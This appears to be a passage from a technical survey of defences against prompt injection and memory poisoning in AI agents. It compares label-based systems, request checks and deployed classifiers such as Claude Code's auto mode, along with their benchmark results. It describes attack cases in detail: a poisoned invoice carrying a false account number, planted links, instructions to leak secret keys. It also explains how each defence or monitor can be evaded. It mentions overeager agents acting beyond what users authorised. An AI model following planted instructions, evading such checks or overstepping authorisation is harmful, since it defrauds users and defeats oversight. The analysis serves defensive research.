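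Louck supports the design with three theorems about a small model of an agent's memory. The model has three slots for entries, allows at most two sessions, and requires two parties for an endorsement. A program explored every state the model could reach.

1. If a gate decides from an item's content, or from a record of ancestry that depends on content, an attack can succeed. The program found the sequence: an attacker's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the action goes through.
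2. Without labels fixed on arrival, the model can reach an insecure state.
3. With fixed labels and the endorsement rule, none of the 3,270 reachable states is insecure.

The program also checked that every possible step from a state that meets the safety conditions preserves security, even if the model never reaches that state. Louck argues by hand that this reasoning holds for any number of entries and sessions. The second theorem shows only that this design needs labels fixed on arrival. Another design might not need them.

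All three theorems assume that the software labels each channel correctly. If an operator listed an email tool as trusted because the connection to it is secure, any stranger's email could be used to support a payment. Requiring two parties for an endorsement would not help, because data already labelled trusted needs no endorsement.

### The benchmark and the case against lineage

Louck also built MEM-INV-Bench, which tests attacks on memory in 12 fields such as finance and healthcare. The main comparison used eight models and gave these attack success rates:

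| Defence | Direct attack | Attack after laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring memories by content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage, in the style of MemLineage | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that last one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Content scores and one-session labels did no better against laundering than no defence. For one-session labels, this result follows from the set-up, because Louck coded that defence to treat everything in memory as clean. A version of FIDES or CaMeL that saved its labels along with the data might do better.

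The zero for TMA-NM also follows largely from the design, because the benchmark gives the software the correct origin of each item and the rule then blocks any action based on an untrusted one. All five defences allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmations. TMA-NM prompts the user about legitimate actions that lack them, and Louck did not measure how often that would happen in practice.

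Two further tests are more informative because they used attacks or memory software that weren't designed for the study. Louck recreated four published attacks, which succeeded 38% of the time without a defence and in none of 1,152 attempts against TMA-NM. The other test used Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded half the time without a defence and in none of 96 attempts with TMA-NM, which keeps its labels in a separate record that Mem0 can't rewrite.

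The result for the lineage defence depends on how the benchmark represents lineage. When the agent paraphrases a poisoned item, the benchmark removes the link between the new note and its source, and the defence then treats the note as trusted by default. MemLineage would also treat the note as trusted if a judge scored the untrusted source too low.

With Coarse weights, MemLineage's links would depend on what was in the context, not on the wording, so paraphrasing couldn't weaken them. In Ouyang and Hou's simulation, the external label survived all five links at every threshold below 1. Louck's first theorem doesn't cover this version, because it concerns ancestry records that depend on content.

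Louck also tested a stricter lineage defence, which blocks an action if the item's ancestry is unclear. The success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries fell from 78% to zero, but attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. The defence also blocked every legitimate action whose ancestry was unclear.

Coarse weights should also stop some of the attacks through tools. If the attacker's text was in the recorded context when the agent saved the tool's answer, the new entry would have an untrusted parent and take that parent's level. Neither paper tests this combination.

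The case is harder when the attacker's text is already in the tool's own database. MemLineage describes tool output as semi-trusted but has no risk level with that name. TMA-NM treats the output of an approved tool as trusted if all the inputs to the call were trusted. Both systems depend on someone having correctly judged which tools return only reliable data.

Coarse weights also fail if the software doesn't record all the parents. As Ouyang and Hou describe it, MemLineage automatically records the entries from the most recent retrieval as parents. An agent might retrieve the poisoned invoice, then search its memory for the company's payment rules, and then write a note based on both. The invoice would still be in the prompt, but only the results of the second search would become parents. If those were all trusted, the note would be trusted too.

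Louck's objection therefore applies to lineage that estimates influence and trusts an entry by default, but not to the agent's own summaries if the software records every parent and gives each one full weight. That version of MemLineage has nearly the same inheritance rule as TMA-NM and is just as prone to label explosion.

Both gates also focus on the values in a proposed action, which can be hard to trace to a particular memory after a model has rewritten them. One of Louck's supporting studies relied on matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. An attack may not even need a false value. A planted note could lead the agent to pay Acme's genuine account twice, and both trusted parties would correctly confirm the account number.

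### Hiding untrusted memories from the planner

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by keeping the planner from reading untrusted memories. A separate model with no tools searches them, and the planner receives only a handle, much like a variable name in FIDES. The planner can read what the user typed, what the user has confirmed and its own notes. Since it never sees the untrusted text, it can't copy that text into notes that are treated as trusted. All tool output enters memory as untrusted, so untrusted text can't become trusted by passing through a trusted tool.

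On Monday, the planner would request the Acme invoice and receive an acknowledgement and a handle. On Tuesday, it would request the account number from the separate model and receive another handle, which would look the same whether or not the search had found the number. When the planner passed that handle to the payment tool, the software would stop and show the user the exact account number, where it came from and the original request. If the user accepted, the software would save a trusted copy of the number for use with the payment tool and make the payment. The instruction to email the bank statements would never reach the planner.

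Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. One of them, Action Integrity, is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or something the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool.

Reasoning Integrity compares two runs with the same user input and the same random choices by the model, but different untrusted content. If the confirmation screens and the user's decisions are also the same, the planner behaves the same way. Untrusted memory can therefore influence the agent only through what the screens display and what the user decides. This applies to whether the agent acts as well as to the values it uses, so a hidden note can't directly cause the planner to pay Acme twice.

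The proof assistant Lean 4 checked both theorems for runs of any length, whereas Louck's exhaustive search covered a model with three memory slots. The Lean proofs cover one user's memory, and the researchers proved the extensions to batches of actions and shared memory by hand. Action Integrity assumes that a user who accepts a value intends to use it with that tool, so a user who accepts the attacker's account number without checking it will still pay the attacker.

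An approval in PerMIT is also broader than one in TMA-NM. Once the user has confirmed Acme's account number for payments, the agent can reuse it for another amount or purpose without asking. This saves the user work, but the agent can then combine separately approved values into an action that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants an instruction that later makes the agent leak private data. When a language model made the decisions at the confirmation step, no attack succeeded on any of the four main models. When the software accepted every request, attacks succeeded only 0–10% of the time, so hiding the text seems to have provided most of the protection. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted every attack even without a defence. The benchmark has only 20 test attacks for each type of memory, too few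 to rule out a success rate of several per cent. The models at the confirmation step also rejected 8–32% of legitimate requests.

The same tests showed a practical weakness of labels. In the benchmark's own label-based defence, searching the user's email marked the session as untrusted in one part of the software, but the check on outgoing email read a different part, so four attacks got through that the policy would otherwise have blocked.

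### Sharing endorsements

Confirming every value is tedious, so PerMIT also lets users share their confirmations. In the main version, once ten people or agents have approved a memory for a tool, it becomes available to everyone without another check. If a reviewer rejects a memory, its promotion stops, and later users who need it form a panel of up to 31. It takes twenty votes to restore the memory and twelve to remove it from the shared memory.

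The researchers calculated that a poisoned entry has at most a 0.9% chance of promotion per attempt, assuming that honest reviewers catch it 60% of the time and the attacker controls two identities. Nearly all of that risk comes from the panel wrongly clearing the entry, so requiring more than ten approvals would barely reduce it.

The researchers' simulations show that the risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes. In their trial with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted entries won general approval. But every reviewer in a given run came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots, much like Louck's trusted parties that share an administrator.

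### Labelling single items and keeping memory clean

Labeling less data as untrusted can also reduce the number of confirmations. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. If everything saved from the session took the strictest combined label, even the preference would be labeled untrusted and secret.

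AgentKernel labels each memory separately. It divides the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts the items worth saving, and works out which segments support each item. It then looks for the least restrictive label that fits those segments. For example, a preference can stay trusted and public even if a fact saved from a web page is labeled untrusted.

This brings back the problem of estimating influence. An attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between segments, so that the system links a false fact to the user's words and labels it as more trustworthy than it is. Labelling the whole session avoids that mistake. The AgentKernel paper accepts this risk to make memory more usable and relies on separate limits on what tools can do. It presents a design and a security analysis without experiments, and nobody has yet checked its guarantees by machine.

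AgentSys is designed to keep untrusted text out of the main agent's working memory. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentSys* that a planted instruction does more damage the earlier it enters the context, because the model rereads it at every later step. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the instruction arrived at the first call and 15% when it arrived at the second.

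In AgentSys, the main agent specifies the fields it needs, such as an account number and an amount, before it calls a tool. A worker agent reads the tool's output and returns only those fields, and the system discards the worker's context afterward. If the worker requests an action of its own, another model checks the request first. The system can then remove suspicious instructions and let the worker try again.

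On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time with no defence, 2.2% with isolation alone and 0.8% with the full system. Isolation alone reduced utility from 63.5% to 56.1%, but the full system raised it to 64.4%. Wen and colleagues attribute the good utility to a shorter context, which helps the model focus on the task.

The worker's answer can still contain the attacker's text. The software checks that the answer is valid structured data but doesn't enforce the requested fields, and a text field can hold anything. With the Acme invoice, the worker would probably leave out the instruction about the bank statements but return the false account number, because the main agent had asked for the account number. The number would then enter the main agent's memory with no label showing that it came from a stranger.

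## The case for checking actions against the user's request

Agents have to act on text that strangers wrote, such as the oven temperature in a recipe, the amount due on a bill, or an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. People who favour checking actions against the user's request accept that such text will influence the agent. They want to check whether each action serves the user's goal, whatever text prompted it.

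*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes checking actions against the user's request as replacing the question "Is this harmful?" with "Does this serve the intended tasks?" In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about a restaurant in Zurich and email the summary to Alice. An attacker has added an instruction to the page telling the agent to first send Alice a link to another website. The user didn't ask for this, but a filter that searches for dangerous commands might miss it because emailing a link looks harmless.

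Origin labels alone don't distinguish the two emails either, because the summary and the link come from the same untrusted page and so carry the same label. The emails can be distinguished only by comparing them with the user's request. CaMeL already partly relies on the request, since it writes its whole program from it before reading any data.

### What a request check tests

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, list four properties that a secure action must have:

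- Task alignment: the user's goal is one the agent may pursue, and the agent's steps so far serve it.
- Action alignment: the proposed action serves that goal.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source, such as the logged-in user.
- Data isolation: information goes only to people and systems that may receive it.

A request check tests task alignment and action alignment. Source authorisation is a matter for integrity labels, and data isolation for confidentiality labels.

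An agent can stay on task and still take an action that the user's request doesn't authorise. Suppose a user asks a cooking assistant to suggest recipes, and it turns on the microphone to listen for mentions of ingredients. The assistant is still working on recipes, but the request doesn't authorise recording, so action alignment fails. This can happen without an attacker, so checking actions against the request can catch an agent's own bad judgement. A check on where data came from would miss this if everything the agent had read was trusted.

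With a letter for each property, the formula that Siu and colleagues give for a secure action is:

secure = T ∧ A ∧ (S ∨ A) ∧ D

Here T is task alignment, A is action alignment, S is source authorisation, D is data isolation, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The term (S ∨ A) makes an instruction from an unauthorised source acceptable if the action serves the user's goal. For example, if a user says "follow this recipe", the agent can use the oven temperature on the page.

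The formula also makes source authorisation redundant. It already requires A, and (S ∨ A) is true whenever A is, so no action can fail because of its source alone. Yet Siu and colleagues describe an action that should fail for that reason, in which a recipe page tells the agent to pay for the ingredients with the card ending in 9876. They accept that the purchase serves the user's goal but call it a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. Their formula would allow the purchase. The formula fits the case for checking actions against the request, but the card example supports checking their source as well.

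Siu and colleagues present these tests as ideals that real systems can only approximate. They also warn that a model acting as judge may be inconsistent, or unreliable against an attacker. Existing designs differ mainly in what they compare the agent's action with.

### Judging steps against the goal

Task Shield, the system that Jia and colleagues built, compares instructions directly with the user's goals. A model first extracts the goals from the user's messages. It then extracts anything that looks like an instruction from tool outputs and from the agent's own messages, including its tool calls. For each instruction e, the model gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each goal t, and Task Shield adds up the scores:

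S(e) = Σₜ s(e, t)

If the total is zero, Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned. Opening the restaurant page would score well, because the summary depends on it. The instruction to send the link should score zero. Task Shield would pass the page to the agent with a warning. If the agent still tried to send the link, Task Shield would block the email and remind the agent of the user's goals.

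Jia and colleagues chose a scale because yes-or-no judgements were too coarse for ambiguous cases. But the threshold is so lenient that the agent sends the email even if the judge gives the link only 0.1 because Alice might find it useful.

The Task Shield paper reports that, in AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, the defense reduced attack success from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised utility under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. The tests ran each task once, on a model that is now well out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

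Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) at Meta released AlignmentCheck as part of *LlamaFirewall*. It examines the agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's goal. They described AlignmentCheck as experimental, although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall, the wider set of defences, in production. AlignmentCheck and a filter for injected text together reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

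Checking each step separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later makes the repository public. Each step may serve the task, but together they expose the file.

### Turning the request into rules

Another approach is to determine what the agent may do from the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. In the simplest version, a model lists the tools the task needs and the software removes the rest. According to Siu and colleagues, this tool filter reduced attack success on AgentDojo by 88%, while marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request reduced it by at most 28%. But the filter doesn't check the arguments passed to each tool, so an agent allowed to email Alice can also email a stranger.

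*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write rules about arguments too, and ordinary code to enforce them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions, and the code blocks any call that no rule allows. For the request about Alice, the model might write one rule that lets the agent open the restaurant page and another that lets it email any text to Alice.

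These rules would stop the agent from emailing the user's files to a stranger. They wouldn't stop it from sending the planted link, because that email also goes to Alice, and a rule can't specify the text of a summary that nobody has written yet. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks like this, which stay within the permissions the task needs.

Rules made at the start can also be too narrow. In the Progent example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email headed "TODOs for the week". At first the agent only needs to find that email. The tasks include summarising recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires new permissions. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, which would also require a new permission.

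Progent lets the model propose new rules after each step. An SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then compares them with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs no approval if the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. Limiting Slack messages to the user's own account passes this test. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. It doesn't protect against a first policy that was too permissive or an approval that the user gave carelessly.

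With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility dropped little on either. These runs simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion, so the results measure how well GPT-4o wrote the rules and don't test monotonic confinement. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates cut attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

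### Comparing actions with an expected plan

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also predicts the order of the agent's tool calls. Before the agent reads any outside data, a planner writes the shortest sequence of calls that should complete the request. It adds a checklist of the arguments each call needs and where their values should come from. For the request about Alice, the plan would be to open the page and then email her a summary.

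If the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT's response depends on what the tool can do. It automatically allows tools that only read, so the agent could look up Alice's address in the user's contacts. For tools that change data or contact other people, DRIFT uses a model to check whether the call fits the user's intent. If the call fails this check, DRIFT refers it to the user. Allowing all reading carries some risk, because an agent can leak data just by opening a web address that contains it.

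DRIFT also uses a model to find instructions in tool outputs that conflict with the user's request, and software removes them before they enter the agent's memory. This step would probably delete the instruction to send Alice the link. It can also stop some attacks that need no tool call, such as an instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer.

Li and colleagues tested DRIFT on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, adding one part at a time:

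| Parts in use | Utility without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan, with departures judged | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Full DRIFT, with instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but lowered utility by 20 percentage points. It did about as well as the flexible version on tasks of one or two steps, but its task success rate fell sharply on tasks of three or more. Judging departures from the plan recovered most of the lost utility but more than doubled attack success, so the judge must have approved some planted steps or they must have been treated as harmless reading. In the same study, Progent had an attack success rate of 9.4%, much higher than the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues measured with the larger GPT-4o.

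PlanGuard, which Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, introduced, keeps its reference plan fixed but tolerates differences in how the agent carries it out. An isolated planner sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It produces a reference set, which contains the tool calls that the request should need. PlanGuard then compares each call the agent proposes with this set:

1. If the call exactly matches one in the set, it runs.
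2. If the set doesn't contain the tool, PlanGuard blocks the call.
3. If the set contains the tool but with different arguments, a second model decides whether the difference is harmless.

For the request about Alice, the planner would list opening the restaurant page and sending her an email. If the agent opens the exact address the planner listed, the call passes. If the agent adds "https://" to the address, the second model should recognise that it's the same page and allow the call. The second model also has to judge the email with the summary, because the planner couldn't know what the summary would contain.

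The email with the planted link also goes to the second model, because the set contains the email tool. The outcome then depends on whether that model detects that a link to another website isn't a summary. If the attacker had told the agent to delete a file, PlanGuard would have blocked the call without consulting a model. It would also block a harmless search of the user's contacts if the planner hadn't listed one.

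The reference set has no order and doesn't limit how often a call may run. If the user gave the full details of a payment and planted text led the agent to make it twice, both calls would match exactly.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output, so that the model's resistance to such commands wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. PlanGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero, with false alarms in 1.49% of harmless cases. Without the second model, it still stopped every attack, but false alarms rose to 27% in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. They didn't measure how many tasks the agent completed.

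InjecAgent makes a zero attack success rate easier to achieve. Its tasks need only one tool call on average (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *AgentDyn*), so the planner has little to predict. It also lists its 62 attacker tools separately from its 17 user tools, so the rule against unlisted tools probably stopped most of the attacks. An attack that misuses a listed tool, like the link to Alice, would be a harder test.

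### Predicting only the next step

Li, who led the work on DRIFT, also led AgentDyn, a benchmark meant to show where fixed plans fail. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and take 7.1 steps on average. In every task, the agent has to change its plan based on what it finds and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, it may need to fetch a one-time passcode from the user's email to log in. By comparison, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require replanning.

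On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, utility fell from 53.3% without a defence to 30.0% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Attack success was below 2% with both. Li and colleagues found that Progent had difficulty assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and its errors accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the agent has to predict. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it might need next. The agent can still use other tools, but ActGuard examines those calls differently.

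If the agent chooses an unexpected tool, ActGuard looks for the text that caused the choice. It takes the five passages from earlier tool outputs that are most relevant to the call and scores each one:

Δ(s) = (1/|f|) log [P(f | H) / P(f | H∖s)] − (1/|g|) log [P(g | H) / P(g | H∖s)]

Here f is the tool the agent chose, g is the most likely of the predicted tools, and H is the request and history. H∖s is H with passage s hidden, and P is the probability a model gives to a tool's name. Dividing by |f| and |g|, the lengths of the names in tokens, keeps long names from distorting the result. A positive score means the passage favoured the unexpected tool over the predicted one. Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, stands in for the agent's model.

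If the agent chooses an expected tool, ActGuard searches for passages that match the call's arguments, such as a web address or an account number. In either case, a verifier model reads the suspect passages alongside the user's request and decides whether any contains a planted instruction. ActGuard hides the passages that contain one and has the agent choose its action again.

After opening the restaurant page, the agent would probably predict that it needs the email tool. When it tried to email the planted link, ActGuard would trace the link back to the page, find the instruction next to it and hide that passage. The agent could still use the rest of the page for its summary. If the agent searched the user's contacts for Alice's address, ActGuard would look for what caused the call and allow it if the verifier found nothing malicious.

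In AgentDyn's daily-life tasks, attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time with the full system and 24.5% of the time when it did not check arguments. Many attacks evidently use a tool that the user's task might need anyway.

Wang and colleagues also tested how often predictions matched the agent's actions. Next-tool predictions covered the agent's choice 59–72% of the time without an attack and 54–70% under attack, depending on the model. Plans for the whole task matched its actions only 10–16% of the time without an attack and never under attack. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because a whole-task plan has to get every step right.

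On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard reduced attack success from 33.9% to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues then compared it with DRIFT and Progent on AgentDyn, where utility is again measured without an attack:

| Defence | Utility, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Utility, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attack success, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 51.1% | 70.0% | 5.4% |
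| Progent | 6.7% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.6% | 33.9% | 0.9% |
| ActGuard | 48.3% | 2.1% | 60.0% | 0.0% |

ActGuard did not reduce utility with GPT-4o-mini, but it reduced utility by 10 percentage points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newer model, which resisted most attacks without a defence. The DeepSeek results for the other defences look doubtful. Spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text, reduced utility from 70.0% to 13.3% in the same tests, and the researchers may have combined the older defences with this model incorrectly. The results for GPT-4o-mini agree better with those of Li and colleagues.

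False alarms depended on the verifier. GPT-5-mini, the default, caught 97.4% of the planted passages, and 12.5% of the passages it flagged were harmless. With GPT-4o-mini, 31% of the flagged passages were harmless, and utility under attack was about half as high. ActGuard also slows the agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a task took 106 seconds on average, compared with 54 seconds without a defence and 237 with DRIFT.

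### Requests that leave the plan open

A vague request gives a request check little to compare the agent's actions against. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open. In 12 tasks, the request doesn't specify which actions the agent should take. In another 30, it specifies the actions but not all of their arguments. Only 18 tasks are fully specified.

The request "Pay the bill in the email" doesn't specify an account number. Gong and Deng acknowledge that PlanGuard can confirm that the user wanted a payment but has nothing to compare with the account number in the bill. The instructions for ActGuard's verifier give an account number in a bill as an example of harmless text. Acme's false account number would probably pass both checks.

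The request "Complete my to-do list" doesn't specify the actions, so the agent can't plan them until it has read the list. Task Shield can accept the items on the list as parts of the user's request, which lets the agent proceed. But anyone who can add an item to the list can then give the agent a task, since almost any item serves the goal of completing the list.

One reply is to ask the user when the plan has to expand, as Progent and DRIFT can. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would seldom have to approve anything. Open-ended tasks would probably need more approvals, because more of their steps only become clear during the work. The AgentDyn results may also understate what DRIFT can do with a user present, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without seeking confirmation, and a question to the user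 is counted as a refusal in DRIFT's tests.

ActGuard avoids most of these questions by planning one step at a time. But the agent makes each prediction after reading whatever the last tool returned, which may include planted text.

### Judges that read planted text

If a check uses only the user's request, nothing on a web page can influence it, but it can't determine whether a step the agent has just discovered is legitimate. Including the page's content makes a correct judgment more likely, though misleading content could then cause a wrong one.

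PlanGuard's planner receives only the user's request. Its second model also receives the call's arguments and the reasoning the agent wrote before making the call, and planted text may have shaped both. Gong and Deng reply that an attacker would have to get the agent to copy a complicated instruction into an argument, and that tools reject malformed dates and ID numbers. These format checks protect some arguments, but an email's body and the agent's reasoning can contain any text.

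In Progent, a model first decides whether the rules might need to change, without seeing the latest tool output. If so, it reads the output to write the new rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on prompts at this stage, and recommends that a separate model evaluate the updates in isolation from the agent. The solver already prevents a misled model from adding permissions without approval. A separate model might be harder to mislead, but it would need to know what the to-do list asked for to judge the Slack permission.

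DRIFT and ActGuard both show untrusted text to a model and rely on it to judge the text without obeying it. Ye and colleagues' work on role tags gives reason to doubt that models can do this reliably. In the developers' own tests, however, text aimed at the judging model raised the attack success rate by less than one percentage point for DRIFT and not at all for ActGuard.

ActGuard is also weaker when an agent has already accepted a planted instruction. The agent may then name the attacker's tool as a plausible next step, so the call no longer looks unexpected. ActGuard would still trace the call's arguments, but the attack would succeed if the trace missed the planted passage or the verifier misjudged it.

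Human approval takes the decision away from the model, and it brought attack success to zero in Progent's tests. But it works only if the person knows enough to decide. A user asked for permission to post to Slack may have to open the to-do list to see whether anything on it requires that.

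## Request checks in deployed products

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff had similarly allowed Codex to run every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

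Both companies now offer a second model that approves the agent's actions. Google has added one to the agent in its Chrome browser, alongside human approval. All three models compare the agent's proposed action with the user's request, but they differ in how much other information they receive.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it only in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

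Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the system checks. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can review those edits later. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and work that the agent hands to other agents. Auto mode suspends any rule the user has set that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

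Because project files are exempt, an agent that keeps its notes in the project folder could save planted text there without triggering the classifier. The classifier could catch the problem only when the agent later tried to do something risky because of the note.

A separate detector scans a tool's result for attempts to take control of the agent before the agent receives it. If the detector finds one, it adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text.

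The classifier then judges each action the agent proposes. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes tool results and the agent's other text. The first stage is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it blocks the action, a second stage gets the same material and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, which keeps the cost down.

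When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it stops.

### What the classifier can't see

Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's secret keys to an outside address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never reads the file, so the stated purpose can't affect its decision. It sees only an attempt to send keys to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block it. Removing the agent's own writing from the classifier's input gives similar protection against excuses, such as a claim that the user has already agreed.

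Planted text can still reach the classifier through the tool calls, as it can with PlanGuard's second model.

The classifier also can't determine where values came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent tries to act on "job abc123" when the user never gave that number, and the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. It also couldn't distinguish the real account number from the false one in the Acme payment. Its rules treat details the agent chose as unauthorised until the user agrees to them, so it might well block payment to either account.

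When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier caught fewer actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and that the agent's account influenced the classifier's decision. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions the user had clearly asked for.

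Hiding text also causes a problem when one agent hands work to another. The classifier monitoring the second agent would mistake the first agent's instructions for the user's, the same gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between separate copies of CaMeL. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions at the handover, while the classifier can still compare them with what the user wrote. It also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

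Anthropic has restored some of the missing context without showing the classifier untrusted text. Software now checks whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything to it, and whether a command would discard uncommitted changes. These additions followed a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. For the Acme payment, a look-up in the company's supplier register could provide the missing context in the same way.

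### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the Apollo work:

| Classifier | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. The real actions all came from Anthropic's own staff, whose work may differ from other people's.

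An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

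An agent can usually recover from a false alarm by retrying once in a different way. But even a low rate of false alarms per action adds up over a long session. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, though some of those blocks will have been correct.

### Auto mode against human reviewers

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

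The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

People protecting their own code might be more careful than paid testers whose own work isn't at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about the hardest judgement for auto mode, which is whether a risky action falls within what the user asked for. The study does show that asking a person to approve every action is a weak safeguard, at least when most prompts are routine.

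Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

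### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google announced its check, the User Alignment Critic, in December 2025. Parker (2025) describes it in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* as a separate model, built with Gemini, that receives only metadata about each proposed action. The critic decides whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and it can hand control back to the user if it keeps failing. The design draws partly on CaMeL.

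Parker claims that web content can't poison the critic directly. It could still do so indirectly, because the planner reads the page and chooses the action that the metadata describes. How much the critic can detect depends on what counts as metadata, which Parker doesn't specify. In the earlier example of the restaurant summary for Alice, a critic that received only "send an email to Alice" couldn't detect the planted link.

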